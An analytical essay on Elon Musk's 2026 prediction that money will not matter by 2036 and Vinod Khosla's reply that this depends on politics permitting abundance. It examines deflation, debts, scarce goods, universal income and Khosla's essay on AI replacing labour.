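# Vinod Khosla's reply to Elon Musk's prediction that money will not matter in 2036

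## What Musk and Khosla said in July 2026

In July 2026 Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket and AI company SpaceX, predicted that "money won't matter in 2036". He said in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026) that AI and robots would by then produce more goods and services than anyone could consume. Vinod Khosla, a Silicon Valley investor with an early stake in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, replied on the social network X that this would hold "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Abundance here means enough cheap goods and services to meet most material wants.

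The two remarks raise three questions that are easy to confuse: whether abundance will come, whether money would then lose its use, and who would benefit. Answering one does little to answer the others. For example, robots could make goods very cheap in a country where most people have no income to buy them, and a very rich society might go on using money much as a poor one does.

### Money, income and prices

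Economists usually give money three uses. It is a means of payment, so a baker can sell bread for cash even if he doesn't want what the customer produces. It is a unit of account, which lets people compare the price of a loaf with a month's rent. It is also a store of value, since this month's wages will still buy something next year. A claim that money will stop mattering could be about any of these uses, and one could disappear without the others.

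People get money mainly from wages and salaries or from things they own, which can bring in rent, interest, dividends and capital gains. Capital gains are profits from selling an asset, such as shares, for more than it cost. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work; most of the rest goes to owners of capital. Most households live mainly on wages. If machines took over most work, output could grow while wages shrank, and the extra income would go to whoever owned the machines unless the state redistributed some of it.

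One way for the state to do that is a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone that covers basic needs and has no work requirement. Musk prefers the phrase "universal high income", by which he means state payments large enough to give everyone a high standard of living without work. Such payments would have to replace a good salary. In a social media post that Common Dreams quoted, he described them as cheques from the federal government and called them the best remedy for unemployment caused by AI.

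Deflation is a sustained fall in the general level of prices. If laptops get cheaper but rents go up by more, that is not deflation. Deflation helps savers and hurts people with mortgages, because their debt stays the same while prices and often wages fall. In the interview, Musk defined inflation as the ratio of money to goods and services, and he predicted deflation because he expected output to grow faster than the money supply. His definition is a theory of why prices change, and people can use the word "deflation" without accepting it.

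### The interview

Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, questioned Musk for about 90 minutes at Tesla's factory in Texas, and the magazine released the video on Thursday 23 July. The interview may have been recorded on Monday 20 July, the date given in Basenor's *The Economist's Musk Interview* (2026), a post on the blog of a company that sells Tesla accessories. Fortune and other outlets give only the Thursday date.

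Beddoes began by asking what the world would be like in ten years if Musk succeeded. The year 2036 therefore came from her question, but Musk stood by it, and at the end of the conversation he again put the "singularity" of AI and robots ten years away. He expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and thought the most likely result was an age in which "anyone can have anything they can think of". He immediately added that a massive pandemic or a world war could derail this, so his forecast was already conditional before Khosla added his own condition.

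She then asked how his companies would make money. SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June, and the question came from its prospectus, the document a company files for investors before such a sale. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) reports that SpaceX put its total potential market at $28.5 trillion and assigned 93% of that to AI. But Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that Starlink, the satellite internet service, brought in nearly 70% of revenue in 2025, while the AI segment lost $6.4 billion.

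Musk replied by describing digital intelligence, humanoid robots and a "quasi-infinite economy". Beddoes pointed out that people were buying his shares because they expected him to make money, and asked whether he would be selling robots. Musk then made "another prediction", that money would not matter in 2036. He used it to avoid her question about profits, which he never answered. When she asked again whether he would sell the robots or use them to produce goods himself, he said it would be vanity to think he would control an AI vastly smarter than he was. He conceded that people would need money "between now and then".

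About half an hour in, Beddoes asked how people without jobs would live. Musk said the Treasury would issue cheques to provide a universal high income. He expected to pay many trillions in tax, which he said was fine, though he thought taxation would become "somewhat irrelevant" too. Beddoes kept returning to the politics, suggesting that frightened voters might try to stop the technology, or that a far-left government might nationalise his companies or raise taxes exorbitantly. Musk granted that the transition would be bumpy. When she asked what governments should do, he repeated an earlier proposal that AI companies check each other's models for dangers. Beddoes had more than once raised the difficulty that Khosla raised a few days later, and Musk had no developed answer to it.

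Musk had been saying similar things for months. Around the time of the SpaceX share sale, he told Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE competitions, that money would stop being relevant "at some point in the future" (Gioino, 2026, *Elon Musk said money doesn’t matter. Then he rolled out X Money*). In The Economist interview he specified 2036, and the interviewer asked where the revenue would come from.

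### Khosla's post and the reports of it

*Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published by Fortune on Monday 27 July, quotes two fragments of Khosla's reply. Khosla wrote that he would "modify" Musk's prediction, and that it would come true "only if the politics permits this great abundance". He also linked to "AI: Dystopia or Utopia?", an essay he had published on his firm's website in 2024. Lichtenberg gives no date for the post, which presumably went up between the interview's release on Thursday and the article's publication on Monday.

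Much of what readers then took for Khosla's reply came from the essay and Fortune's headline. The word "dystopia" is in the essay's title and in the headline, where Khosla warns that Musk's vision could turn into one. The quoted words of the post contain no such warning. A line about a small elite thriving while everyone else faces instability also comes from the essay. Lichtenberg thinks Khosla used Musk's prediction to introduce a different argument, that producing abundance and distributing it fairly are separate problems. That may be a fair reading of the essay, but it is an inference about the post.

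Later reports blurred the difference further. On 28 July, *马斯克说十年后钱将不再重要，硅谷风投大佬回应* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, presented the sentence about the elite as part of the post itself. A day later Gioino wrote that, for Khosla, the prediction holds only if politics allows the abundance "to be shared", although Khosla's quoted word was "permits".

Khosla's verb could mean that politics must not block the use of AI (the adoption reading) or that politics must share out the gains from AI (the distribution reading). His remarks in March 2026 fit the adoption reading. At a forum covered by Fortune (2026), he called politics the single biggest danger to AI adoption and gave the example of a New York bill that would ban AI from offering medical or legal advice. Taken alone, the July sentence also leans that way, since people more naturally speak of permitting an activity than of permitting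 a share-out. The link to the essay supports the distribution reading, and he may well have meant both.

By "only if", Khosla says that favourable politics are necessary, but not that they would be enough. He is therefore not committed to the year 2036 or to the view that money will lose its use. But people do not normally use "modify" for a prediction they reject, and Khosla does not dispute in the quoted fragments that machines could produce the abundance.

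### The mockery

Most of the ridicule was about Musk himself. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* described him as rambling and then losing his temper with a journalist who asked the follow-up questions that friendly podcasters leave out. Musk had compared future work to growing vegetables at home, with results less perfect than the shop's but a nice touch when friends come to dinner, and Gizmodo retorted that backyard tomatoes frequently taste much better. Much of the article covers the later part of the interview, on foreign aid, immigration and Europe, which did turn hostile but has little bearing on 2036. Musk afterwards called Beddoes a "woke NPC" (a non-player character, a video game figure that follows a script) and a "traitor to the west", according to The London Economic.

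In TechRadar's *Elon Musk's age of abundance is an AI pipe dream*, the columnist Lance Ulanoff called Musk's promise snake oil and contrasted it with the homeless people he passes in New York. He also objected that energy and resources are limited, which is a proper economic argument regardless of who made the prediction.

Lichtenberg describes a widely upvoted Reddit thread that argued over Musk's record as a forecaster and the future of capitalism. Musk himself had told Beddoes that his "batting average" was very good, though his timing might be off, and compared himself to Cassandra, the prophetess of Greek myth whom nobody believed. Similarly, one person who replied to Khosla's post said that Musk is often right in the end but usually 10 to 15 years early. Of all the jibes, this one bears most directly on the forecast, because it would move the date from 2036 to between 2046 and 2051,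 but the 10 to 15 years is a commenter's rule of thumb and has not been measured.

Recent events had given people material for jokes about Musk's wealth. The SpaceX share sale had made him the world's first trillionaire, with a peak fortune of $1.45 trillion. Six weeks later Forbes estimated his fortune at roughly $695.7 billion, and on 24 July, the day after the interview came out, he posted "(Former) Trillionaire" on X. On 27 July, Gioino reports, X began to roll out X Money, a payment service with a deposit account and a metal debit card, which Musk announced with the words "This is money".

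None of this refutes Musk, who can sell a payment service in 2026 and consistently believe that nobody will need one in 2036. Bellofiore and Vertova (2026), in *The billionaire who did away with money*, found a more interesting contradiction: Musk predicted that money would soon lose its importance, yet he still valued wealth for the power it gives its owner to shape what comes next. He had told Beddoes that his fortune really gives him control, for a time, over where his companies go, although he expected even that to stop mattering once AI was in charge. Until then, money might become unimportant for buying groceries while shares still mattered as votes.

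The reception was not all hostile. *Elon Musk's version* (2026), from the AI section of the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, called Musk's political views often reprehensible but still recommended the interview, arguing that the entrepreneur deserves study apart from the politician.

### What each man stands to gain

Tesla is developing a humanoid robot, Optimus. SpaceX has bought xAI, Musk's AI company, which had already merged with X, so one company now owns the rockets, the satellites, the chatbot Grok and the social network. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that Musk holds 85.1% of SpaceX's votes. SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.67 billion. It also has a contract to supply computing power to Anthropic, a rival AI developer, for $1.25 billion a month, so Musk profits from AI's growth even where rivals' models are better than his own.

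Both companies are asking their shareholders to wait. Tesla's shares fell 14.5% on the day the interview came out, after results showed that price cuts and a 142% jump in capital spending on AI, robotaxis and Optimus had reduced its operating margin to 1.4%. The Economist reports in *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* that SpaceX had by then dropped from a peak value of $2.6 trillion to $1.6 trillion, and remarks that Musk's decision to look on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests". That seems right about his prediction of abundance, since investors who expect it soon have a reason to put up with losses now. His prediction that money will not matter is a stranger pitch to investors, because a share is a claim on future profits. Beddoes made the same point when she doubted that the people who had bought his shares agreed with him.

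Khosla grew up in India, co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems and now runs the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures. Fortune credits him with the biggest return in the history of venture capital, on the network equipment maker Juniper Networks. His stake in OpenAI, which competes directly with Musk's AI business, gains value if AI spreads quickly and loses value if laws slow the spread. On the adoption reading, his condition is what one would expect an investor in his position to say. The distribution reading fits his interests less well, since owners of AI companies would probably pay for much of the sharing, and he does favour a higher tax on capital gains. He told Fortune in March 2026, "I don't need more money at age 71" (Lichtenberg 2026). People are poor judges of their own motives, so his support for the tax is stronger evidence than this remark.

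The two have also quarrelled in public for years, and "modify" was a friendly word by comparison. *Elon Musk spars with venture capitalist Vinod Khosla over Trump* (McKenna, 2024) describes a dispute over Donald Trump. ThePrint's *Indian-American businessman Vinod Khosla & Elon Musk trade barbs on X* (2026) reports quarrels over Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, public access to a beach near Khosla's property, and, in January 2026, race, when Khosla urged staff at Musk's companies to quit.

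## Musk's argument that money will lose its purpose

Musk defines an economy as the production of goods and services, which takes intelligence and a way to move matter. He told The Economist in the interview that AI would supply the intelligence. It still lacks "end effectors", the engineering term for the parts of a machine that grip and move things, and he expects humanoid robots to fill that role. He thinks machines will take over desk and phone work very soon, and physical work once the robots are good enough. He compared the result to Stockfish, a chess program that beats the best human players even on a small computer.

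Once machines do the work, the number of workers no longer limits output. Musk asked Beddoes what she wanted money for, then answered that it was for food, housing, transport and entertainment. He argued that if AI and robots provide more of these than anyone could consume, nobody needs money to get them.

This argument has a gap, because plentiful goods don't help people who have no way to get them. For the years before 2036, Musk's answer is that the Treasury will send people cheques. When Beddoes objected that cheques without revenue behind them cause inflation, he replied that he expects deflation. He doesn't explain how people will get goods after 2036, presumably because he thinks goods will be so plentiful that nobody will bother to charge for them. His argument therefore requires prices to fall very far and sellers eventually to stop charging at all.

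### Earlier versions and the Culture novels

Musk had made the argument more abstractly in November 2025, when he called money a "database for labor allocation" on a podcast with the Indian stockbroker Nikhil Kamath (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). On this view, a bank balance records how much of other people's work its owner can call on. Musk gave the example of a castaway with a trillion dollars on a desert island, who has no use for the money because there is nobody to hire. By the same reasoning, money would have no use anywhere if robots did all the work, because there would be no human labor left to allocate.

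But money also allocates things other than labour, such as land, copper and paintings that already exist. If a second castaway controlled the island's only freshwater spring, the two would have something to bargain over even if neither ever worked for the other.

Musk half conceded this on the same podcast. He called energy "the true currency" because no parliament can legislate it into existence, and said power generation would probably become the de facto currency once money had gone. Kamath objected that if solar power in space is practically unlimited, energy can't store wealth either. Musk answered that nobody can really store wealth, only accumulate numbers that induce other people to do things. He had made a similar point at Tesla's 2025 shareholder meeting, saying that if money still existed, people might measure it in watts, according to IT之家's *马斯克预言到2036年金钱将不再重要* (2026). But if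 people quote prices in units of energy and settle debts with them, those units are money, because they serve as a unit of account and a means of payment. Musk would then be predicting a new currency, which is a much smaller change than the end of money.

Musk's model for the moneyless future is the Culture, a society in a series of science fiction novels by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks. Superintelligent machines called Minds run the Culture. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, describes how every citizen carries a terminal for asking the Minds questions and placing orders. In an interview with Strange Horizons, Banks called the Culture "a society without money" and said that its artists are all amateurs because nobody can be a true professional there.

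Beddoes told Musk that Banks was a socialist whose political philosophy was very different from Musk's, and Musk said he wasn't sure he would entirely agree. The sources support Beddoes. Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’*, calls Banks a self-proclaimed socialist, and a passage on Crooked Timber (2013) gives Banks's own formula for life in space habitats, "socialism within, anarchy without". Banks reasoned that people in a hostile environment depend on each other too much to live by the property relations of a planet.

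Instead of using prices, the Culture relies on Minds to decide whether and how to provide what a citizen orders. A society that gave up money would need a similar authority, and Musk seems to accept this, since he told Beddoes that humans are unlikely to be in charge in ten years' time. But Banks didn't think the Minds would remove all scarcity. In *Look to Windward* (2000), so many people want to attend a concert by the composer Ziller that they begin trading favours for tickets. They invite people they dislike to dinner, agree to go camping, and exchange promises about the future, until these favours start to look like money. More robots wouldn't make the seats less scarce, because only so many people can be in one place on one night.

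### What happens to prices

Economists usually test claims like Musk's with the quantity equation, MV = PY. M is the amount of money in the economy, including bank deposits. V is velocity, the number of times a year that an average dollar pays for newly produced goods and services. P is the price level. Y is real output, the quantity of goods and services the economy produces in a year. Total spending (MV) equals the total value of what people bought (PY) by definition, but the equation doesn't explain why any of the four quantities changes. It can be rearranged as P = MV/Y. Musk's ratio of money to goods and services is this formula without V, and it holds as long as V stays constant.

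Musk told Beddoes that output might increase by a thousand percent. That would make it 11 times as large as before, the original 100% plus another 1,000%. If the Treasury's cheques meanwhile raised the money supply to 5 times its old level and velocity didn't change, prices would fall to 5/11 of their old level, a drop of about 55%. Shopping that cost $100 would then cost about $45. Musk didn't say how long the increase would take. Over ten years, it would mean output growing by about 27% a year and prices falling by about 7.6% a year.

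So Musk is right that a government can hand out a lot of new money without causing inflation if output grows fast enough. His weakest assumption is an unstated one about velocity, which depends on what people expect. When they expect prices to fall, they tend to hold on to their money, so velocity drops and prices fall further. But if it were widely believed that money would be useless in 2036, people would hurry to spend it in 2035, which could cause inflation. In the example, velocity would have to rise to 2.2 times its old level to cancel the whole fall in prices.

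Musk also told Kamath that the authorities "simply won't be able to" increase the money supply as fast as output, but it is hard to see why. He told Beddoes that creating money only means changing a database, and a central bank that wanted stable prices could let money grow 11 times along with output. Central banks do struggle when interest rates are close to zero, because much of the extra money sits idle. The cheques Musk proposes would avoid most of that problem if they went to people who would spend them. Whether prices fall would therefore depend largely on policy. On the podcast, Musk expected output to start growing faster than money within about three years.

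New money is also a strange way to pay a permanent income, because each issue covers only one year's cheques. If velocity is 1 and output grows by 27% a year, the money supply can also grow by 27% with stable prices, and the new money comes to about a fifth of that year's total spending. That would pay for generous cheques, although the amount available to the Treasury would be lower, since commercial banks create much of the money in a modern economy when they lend. But if output levels off, the Treasury can't keep issuing new money without raising prices. Musk expects production for people to level off because he thinks the machines will run out of things to do for them. The Treasury would then need taxes or some other income to pay for the cheques.

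Karl Widerquist, a philosopher who has argued for a basic income for decades, makes much the same complaint in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* (2026). He calls the claim about inflation possible but "wishful thinking", and says a government can't rely on it year after year. At some point it would have to restrain the spending of wealthier people, and he thinks well-aimed taxes are the best tool for that. The Indian economist Sanjeev Sanyal was harsher, writing that a universal high income would "bankrupt any government that attempts it", as eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* (2026) reports. That warning would be fair if a government sent out the cheques before robots were producing the extra goods. It has less force against Musk's scenario, in which those goods already exist. Sanyal's real disagreement with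 Musk is about jobs, because he expects AI to create new ones, as earlier technologies did.

The equation never brings prices to zero while people are still spending money and output is finite. In April 2026 Musk wrote that output would be "several orders of magnitude" higher than today's. Three orders of magnitude means 1,000 times, which would take a doubling every year for ten years. With money at 5 times its old level, the $100 basket would then cost 50 cents, which a person with no money still couldn't afford.

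### Debts when prices fall

If prices fall to 5/11 of their old level, each dollar buys 2.2 times as much. A family that owes $300,000 on its house still owes $300,000, but that money now buys what $660,000 bought before, so the lender gains at the family's expense.

Whether the family can repay its mortgage depends on its income in dollars. Suppose it used to earn $60,000 and owes $300,000, or five years' income. If its income rises fivefold, in line with total spending in the example, it earns $300,000 and could clear the debt with one year's pay. But if the parents lose their jobs and live on a cheque of $30,000, the mortgage equals ten years' income. They could lose the house even though the cheque buys what $66,000 used to buy, more than their old salary did. Musk didn't discuss private debts with Beddoes, although he named deflation as the coming problem.

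In *Elon Musk warns the U.S. is ‘1,000% going to go bankrupt’*, Ma (2026) reports Musk's view that only AI and robots can save the United States from its $38.5 trillion debt, on which interest runs to about $1 trillion a year. Ma points out that deflation would make the debt heavier in real terms. In the worked example, it would rise to about $85 trillion at pre-deflation prices.

Both have a point. The burden of a government's debt depends mostly on its size relative to national income, because the government taxes that income. In the quantity equation, national income in dollars, PY, equals MV, so if velocity is constant, the ratio of a given debt to income depends only on the money supply. In the example, the money supply grew fivefold, so the ratio falls to a fifth of what it was. If the money supply had stayed the same, an elevenfold rise in output would have cut prices to an eleventh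 and left the ratio unchanged. Robots would still help by making whatever the government buys cheaper, but a government that had started to pay everyone a high income would quickly use up that saving.

On the podcast, Kamath suggested that interest rates would go to zero under deflation and make the debt a smaller problem, and Musk agreed. But zero interest would help borrowers less than it seems to, because they would repay their loans in dollars that buy more. If prices fall by 7.6% a year, a dollar buys 8.2% more after a year, so even an interest-free loan has a high real interest rate.

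### From cheap to free

Some cheap things become free. Cafés give away sugar and most restaurants serve tap water for nothing, because collecting payment would cost more than the goods are worth. If robots made bread and shirts for a fraction of a cent, shops might stop charging for those too. The quantity equation doesn't rule this out, since it covers only things that people sell. This is probably the best explanation of how Musk's low prices could fall to zero, and it works for goods that machines can keep producing.

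*Kan AI utmana pengars betydelse?* (Gudmundsson, 2026) reports that Fredrik NG Andersson, an economist at Lund University in Sweden, thinks Musk's idea deserves to be taken seriously, though he finds the ten-year timetable much easier to doubt. Andersson describes money as largely a response to scarcity. Societies can produce only a limited amount each year, and money and markets divide it among uses and people. If technology radically reduced scarcity, people would no longer need money to determine how much they may consume.

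But he doesn't think scarcity would disappear. Robots might build millions of homes, he says, without adding any land in the middle of Stockholm, London or New York. AI could make many services nearly free while people's time and attention stay limited. Data centres need electricity, and robots need metals, batteries and factories. Not everybody who wants a beachfront plot, a Van Gogh or a particular vintage of wine can have one. When there isn't enough of something for everyone who wants it, someone has to decide who gets it.

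Some of his examples are stronger than others. Energy and minerals are limited at any given moment, but people can find more, recycle or switch to other materials, and Musk plans to put solar-powered computing in orbit for this reason. These limits would slow the fall in prices and might well make 2036 too early. Central land and Van Goghs are permanently limited because they are positional goods, which means that their supply can't grow with demand or that their value lies in others not having them.

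Attention may be the most awkward of Andersson's examples for Musk, because it requires human labour, which Musk expects money will no longer be needed to allocate. Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) agrees with him that AI will push prices down but expects people to keep selling their work, if only because humans value human interaction. Someone who wants a human teacher or a live singer needs some of that person's time. In the Culture, such people work for pleasure, but there still has to be a way to decide who gets a seat.

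Michael Saylor, the founder of the software firm Strategy, reaches the same conclusion as Andersson, but argues from psychology. He agrees that AI could make necessities very cheap or even free. But people are "status-oriented animals", he said on a podcast quoted in *Elon Musk says AI will make money disappear* (Fore, 2026), and they will move their spending to whatever remains scarce. If everybody has a house, someone will want one twice as big. When cars became ordinary, people wanted Porsches. New Yorkers pay $300 for a restaurant meal although they could feed themselves on $3 a day. Saylor has a financial interest in this argument, since Strategy has made Bitcoin central to its business and Bitcoin's appeal to investors rests on its limited supply.

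Several of his examples prove less than he thinks. Robots could build everyone a bigger house, and perhaps even a private jet. They could also build more Porsches for people who like how they drive. Making more would fail to satisfy only those who want a Porsche because their neighbours don't have one. Andersson's argument doesn't depend on people wanting status, because a town where nobody cared about it would still have to decide who lives by the sea.

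In 2025, Kamath had asked Musk about status, and what people would compete for if everybody had enough. Musk said he wasn't exactly sure, and compared the future to a black hole, where nobody can see past the edge. A little later he remarked that one marshmallow was plenty for him. That answer works for marshmallows, and probably for food in general, but not for goods that people want because others can't have them.

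Musk was bolder in April 2026. When users on X asked how everyone could afford a penthouse, he answered that "everyone can have a penthouse if they want", because output would be so high. Robots could give everyone a flat as large and well fitted as today's penthouses, but a penthouse is at the top of a tall building, where most flats can't be. Royle (2025), in *Bad luck, six-figure earners*, had already asked who would get the larger home in the better location if money disappeared, and Musk's promise doesn't answer that question.

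If even one important good stays scarce, a household can still need a substantial income after everything else becomes much cheaper. A household might spend $60,000 a year, with $24,000 of that going to location, the part of its housing cost that pays for the land rather than the building. If the price of everything else fell by 95%, the remaining $36,000 of spending would drop to $1,800, and the household would need $25,800 a year in total. Its living costs would fall by 57%, which is a large improvement, but location would take up 93% of its budget, up from 40%.

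The cost of the location might also rise above $24,000. The household and its neighbours have each saved $34,200. If they all kept their old incomes and spent the whole saving on bidding for better addresses, they could push the cost of location up to $58,200, and landowners would collect most of the benefit of the robots. This is an upper limit, because people would surely use some of the money for other things.

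Musk has a good reply, and he made half of it when he told Kamath that people won't have to live in a city for their jobs once work is optional. A large part of what people pay for a central address is for access to well-paid work, and without that reason many would move somewhere cheaper. If the household's location cost halved as a result, it would need $13,800 a year. Some land would become almost worthless, but land with views, near beaches or close to family would keep its price.

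### Cheques in a world without money

Musk says that the state will pay everyone a high income and also that money won't matter. The simplest way to reconcile these claims is that the state will send cheques until about 2036 and there will be no money afterwards. His concession that people will need money "between now and then" supports this reading, but he didn't tell Beddoes that universal high income would be temporary. He also named deflation as the problem of the future, and deflation can't happen in a world without prices. Andersson takes the universal high income as a sign that even Musk's future would have to deal with the question of distribution. He compares Musk with Karl Marx, who also expected money and markets to lose their function eventually. Marx wanted common ownership to bring this about, whereas Musk expects private companies to do it by producing so much.

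Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, wrote on X that if money won't matter in 2036, Musk should pledge to give his fortune of about $1 trillion to charity by then, to show that he believes his own forecast. Musk replied, "I am actually going to do something along these lines!", according to Fortune (2026). The pledge would be an imperfect test because Musk also values his shares for their votes, so he could expect money to become useless and still refuse to give them away. A pledge to give away the dividends and sale proceeds while keeping the votes would better separate his desire for money from his desire for control.

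Since then, Musk has varied in how certain he sounds. In a conversation with his biographer Walter Isaacson, recorded in early August and released on 20 October, he again advised against long-term saving for retirement, Kommersant's *ИИ без гроша в кармане* (2026) reports. But when he spoke of what his descendants would inherit after several generations, he said only that he doubted money would still have value by then. If he were certain about 2036, he would have no reason to be doubtful about the next century. In the same week as the release, he promised one SpaceX share to every child in the United States in 2027, a gift worth more than $10 billion in total that is worth having only if money continues to matter for a good while.

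A weaker claim, that money will stop limiting ordinary consumption, survives most of these objections. People would no longer think about the price of food, clothes, transport or a doctor's visit, much as people in rich countries now drink tap water without thinking of the bill. Money would still allocate scarce things, such as central land, original paintings and other people's time. Musk came close to saying this to Kamath when he predicted that the relevance of money "declines dramatically" and added that he wasn't sure we would have it at all. This would still be one of the largest changes in economic history. But "money won't matter" means something stronger in plain English, and the difference has practical consequences.

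Retirement saving is the clearest case. Musk has told people not to worry about "squirreling money away" for 10 or 20 years from now, because he says it won't matter. If he is wrong, someone who followed this advice will be poor in old age, whereas someone who saved will only have missed some holidays if he is entirely right. Under the weaker version, savings would still matter because they would help determine who lives where.

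Even the weaker version assumes that everyone has some income. The household in the example needs $1,800 a year for everything apart from its location. That is almost nothing to a family with a salary or a portfolio of shares, but a family that has lost its wages, owns no shares and gets no cheque can't pay it.

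## Khosla's condition and the essay behind it

Khosla had thought about people without wages long before he replied to Musk. The essay he linked to dates from September 2024, when Royle (2024), in *Silicon Valley billionaire Vinod Khosla says AI will handle 80% of work*, reported its main forecast. The full text, Khosla Ventures' *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, has 13,150 words and is the version Fortune quoted in July 2026. Khosla also wrote a 3,150-word summary, and another text by him, of intermediate length, looks like an earlier draft. The versions differ in a few places, mostly in their numbers.

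### From engines to a basic income

Before the steam engine, people did heavy work with muscle, animals, and simple devices such as levers and pulleys. Engines let them use the energy in coal and oil instead. Khosla thinks AI will do for the mind what engines did for muscle. He puts AI in a different class from the microprocessor, the internet and the mobile phone, which he regards as tools for the brain to use.

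Khosla expects AI to multiply workers' abilities at first, which usually makes workers more valuable, and later to replace them, which has the opposite effect. For about ten years, a person with four or five AI "interns" would get two to five times as much done, and after that the AI would increasingly work alone. When engines took over physical labour, people could move to jobs that needed judgement, and schools prepared them for it. Khosla doubts that this can happen again if machines also have better judgement than people. He made the same argument ten years earlier in Khosla Ventures' *The next technology revolution will drive abundance and income disparity*, where he asked what else humans would have to offer and thought that even creativity might not be safe.

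Khosla estimated that within 25 years AI would be able to do 80% of the work in 80% of jobs, and he has since brought the date forward. If every job contained the same amount of work, this would be 64% of all work. Out of 100 workers, 80 would have jobs that AI could mostly do, and the remaining fifth of their work would keep only 16 of them busy. Adding the 20 whose jobs AI couldn't do, 36 people would still have full-time work. All 80 could keep their jobs only if customers bought five times as much of what they produce.

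A lot depends on how much more people buy when things get cheaper. Khosla's example is the roughly $350 billion a year that Americans spend on doctors' pay. If AI made medical expertise 90% cheaper, patients would have to use ten times as much of it to keep spending constant. They would probably want more preventive and mental health care, but they wouldn't need more treatment for broken legs. In the apparent draft, Khosla thought spending would probably stay the same, but he calls this hard to know in the full text and unlikely in the summary. If patients used only twice as much care, spending would drop to $70 billion. Even if it stayed at $350 billion, much of the money would go to the owners of the AI instead of to doctors.

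This is why Khosla expects labour to lose value relative to capital, and even more relative to ideas and AI technology. Workers' share of income would fall while goods became cheaper. He writes that the present system, left to itself, would probably produce both abundance and wider inequality. He therefore wants the state to redistribute income, and suggests that UBI "may be the best equalizer". He also mentions "transition funds" modelled on Norway's oil fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns can pay for public spending.

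Khosla warns against drastic national measures that would be hard to reverse, and recommends small changes over the next decade. In 2014 he suspected that redistribution would be necessary but wanted it to be the last resort. By the time he wrote the summary, he thought his vision was "only possible with a UBI-like mechanism".

### Khosla's answer to the pessimists

Khosla wrote the essay partly to dispel the picture of a dystopia, although Fortune described him as warning of one in a July 2026 headline. He calls that picture "cognitively lazy" and says the pessimists' fears are mostly unfounded. The danger he stresses most is that China might win the AI race.

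The line about a small elite comes from Khosla's account of what pessimists expect in the economy. He grants that it could happen, "especially in a democracy that drifts without strong policy". In the next sentence he says that redistribution, minimum living standards and new laws can prevent it. Lichtenberg quoted the warning but not that sentence, though he mentioned that Khosla favours a UBI.

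But a fear can be justified even if there is a remedy. Khosla's chapter on economics presents growing inequality as the likely result of doing nothing, so it supports the pessimists more than his opening remarks suggest. He seems to have noticed this. In his May 2025 slides, *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* (Khosla, 2025), he called job loss and inequality "legitimate fears" that policy can address.

Khosla also thinks a small elite is unlikely because AI tools are cheap and easy to use, so many small firms can compete. He adds that no head of a technology company is likely to own close to a controlling interest. Musk is a large exception, with 85.1% of the votes at SpaceX. Cheap tools also spread the use of AI more than its ownership. A business built on another company's model still pays that company, so if a few companies own the best models, they can collect fees from everyone else.

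### "By permission of democracy"

Khosla's optimism depends on a premise he has repeated for years, that capitalism exists "by permission of democracy". The owners of a data centre can keep its profits because property, company and tax laws let them, and voters can elect people who will change those laws. He also points out that the present rules already favour some kinds of income. His example in 2014 was that American employers had to provide health insurance, which made labour more expensive, while generous depreciation rules made machines cheaper. On this view, a government that redistributes the gains from AI is changing rules that earlier governments chose.

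In the essay, this premise is a reason for hope, because voters can insist on a share. By March 2026 Khosla was also using it to warn people like himself. "You can't leave 80% of the population behind," he said in an interview reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able to do 80%*, and he predicted that voters would otherwise "revoke capitalism". In *We will need a new tax code for the wealth AI creates*, published in the Financial Times that June, he proposed tax changes and described the alternative as a democracy with mass underemployment deciding that capitalism itself is the problem.

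He also thinks abundance weakens the usual argument against redistribution. Economists worry that high taxes discourage people from working and investing, which leaves less to share. Lichtenberg reports that Khosla asked in an interview with Fortune why anyone should focus on efficiency if extreme abundance removes the need for it. This is persuasive about work, since it matters little whether taxes discourage people from doing what machines do better, but less so about investment. Somebody has to pay for the robots and power stations, and private investors will want a return until abundance arrives.

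The bigger problem with the premise is that voters may have the power to redistribute and not use it. Khosla himself gives the example that after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, the United States lost tens of millions of manufacturing jobs to cheaper labour abroad, and the government did little for the people who had held them. His number is much too high, because American manufacturing never employed more than about 20 million people. But the losses were real, and the United States, though a democracy, accepted the gains from trade without doing much to compensate the losers. Khosla also noted in 2014 that large established companies tend to shape the rules, at least in the United States.

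He answers that abundance will make people more generous. He offers no evidence for this, and rich countries already differ widely in how much they redistribute, so wealth alone doesn't determine it. Abundance would certainly make redistribution more affordable, but that is a weaker claim.

### What politics would have to permit

If Khosla's July post is about adoption, his condition is that politics must let people use AI. If that condition failed, the law might, for example, still require patients to pay a doctor even though software could diagnose their illness for a few cents. Many goods would stay scarce and expensive. Most people would keep their jobs, and money would matter much as it does now.

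Khosla states a very similar condition in the essay, where he writes that AI may be able to do a job and yet not all societies will allow it to. He imagines that a village in India could offer him better care than a doctor at Stanford, because India might adopt AI faster while established interests slow it down in the United States. His list of obstacles to utopia also fits the condition, since it includes the actors' union, politicians who exploit fear, hostility to technology, and news coverage that dwells on AI's failures. He also lists technical setbacks and a shortage of investment, but not a failure to share the gains.

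Khosla was still worried about adoption in March 2026, when he called politics the biggest danger to it. At the same event he predicted that fear of AI would be the main issue in the 2028 presidential election (Munis, 2026, *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla thinks 80% of jobs could vanish*). That month he also criticised Germany, where labour law keeps robots from working in shops on Sundays.

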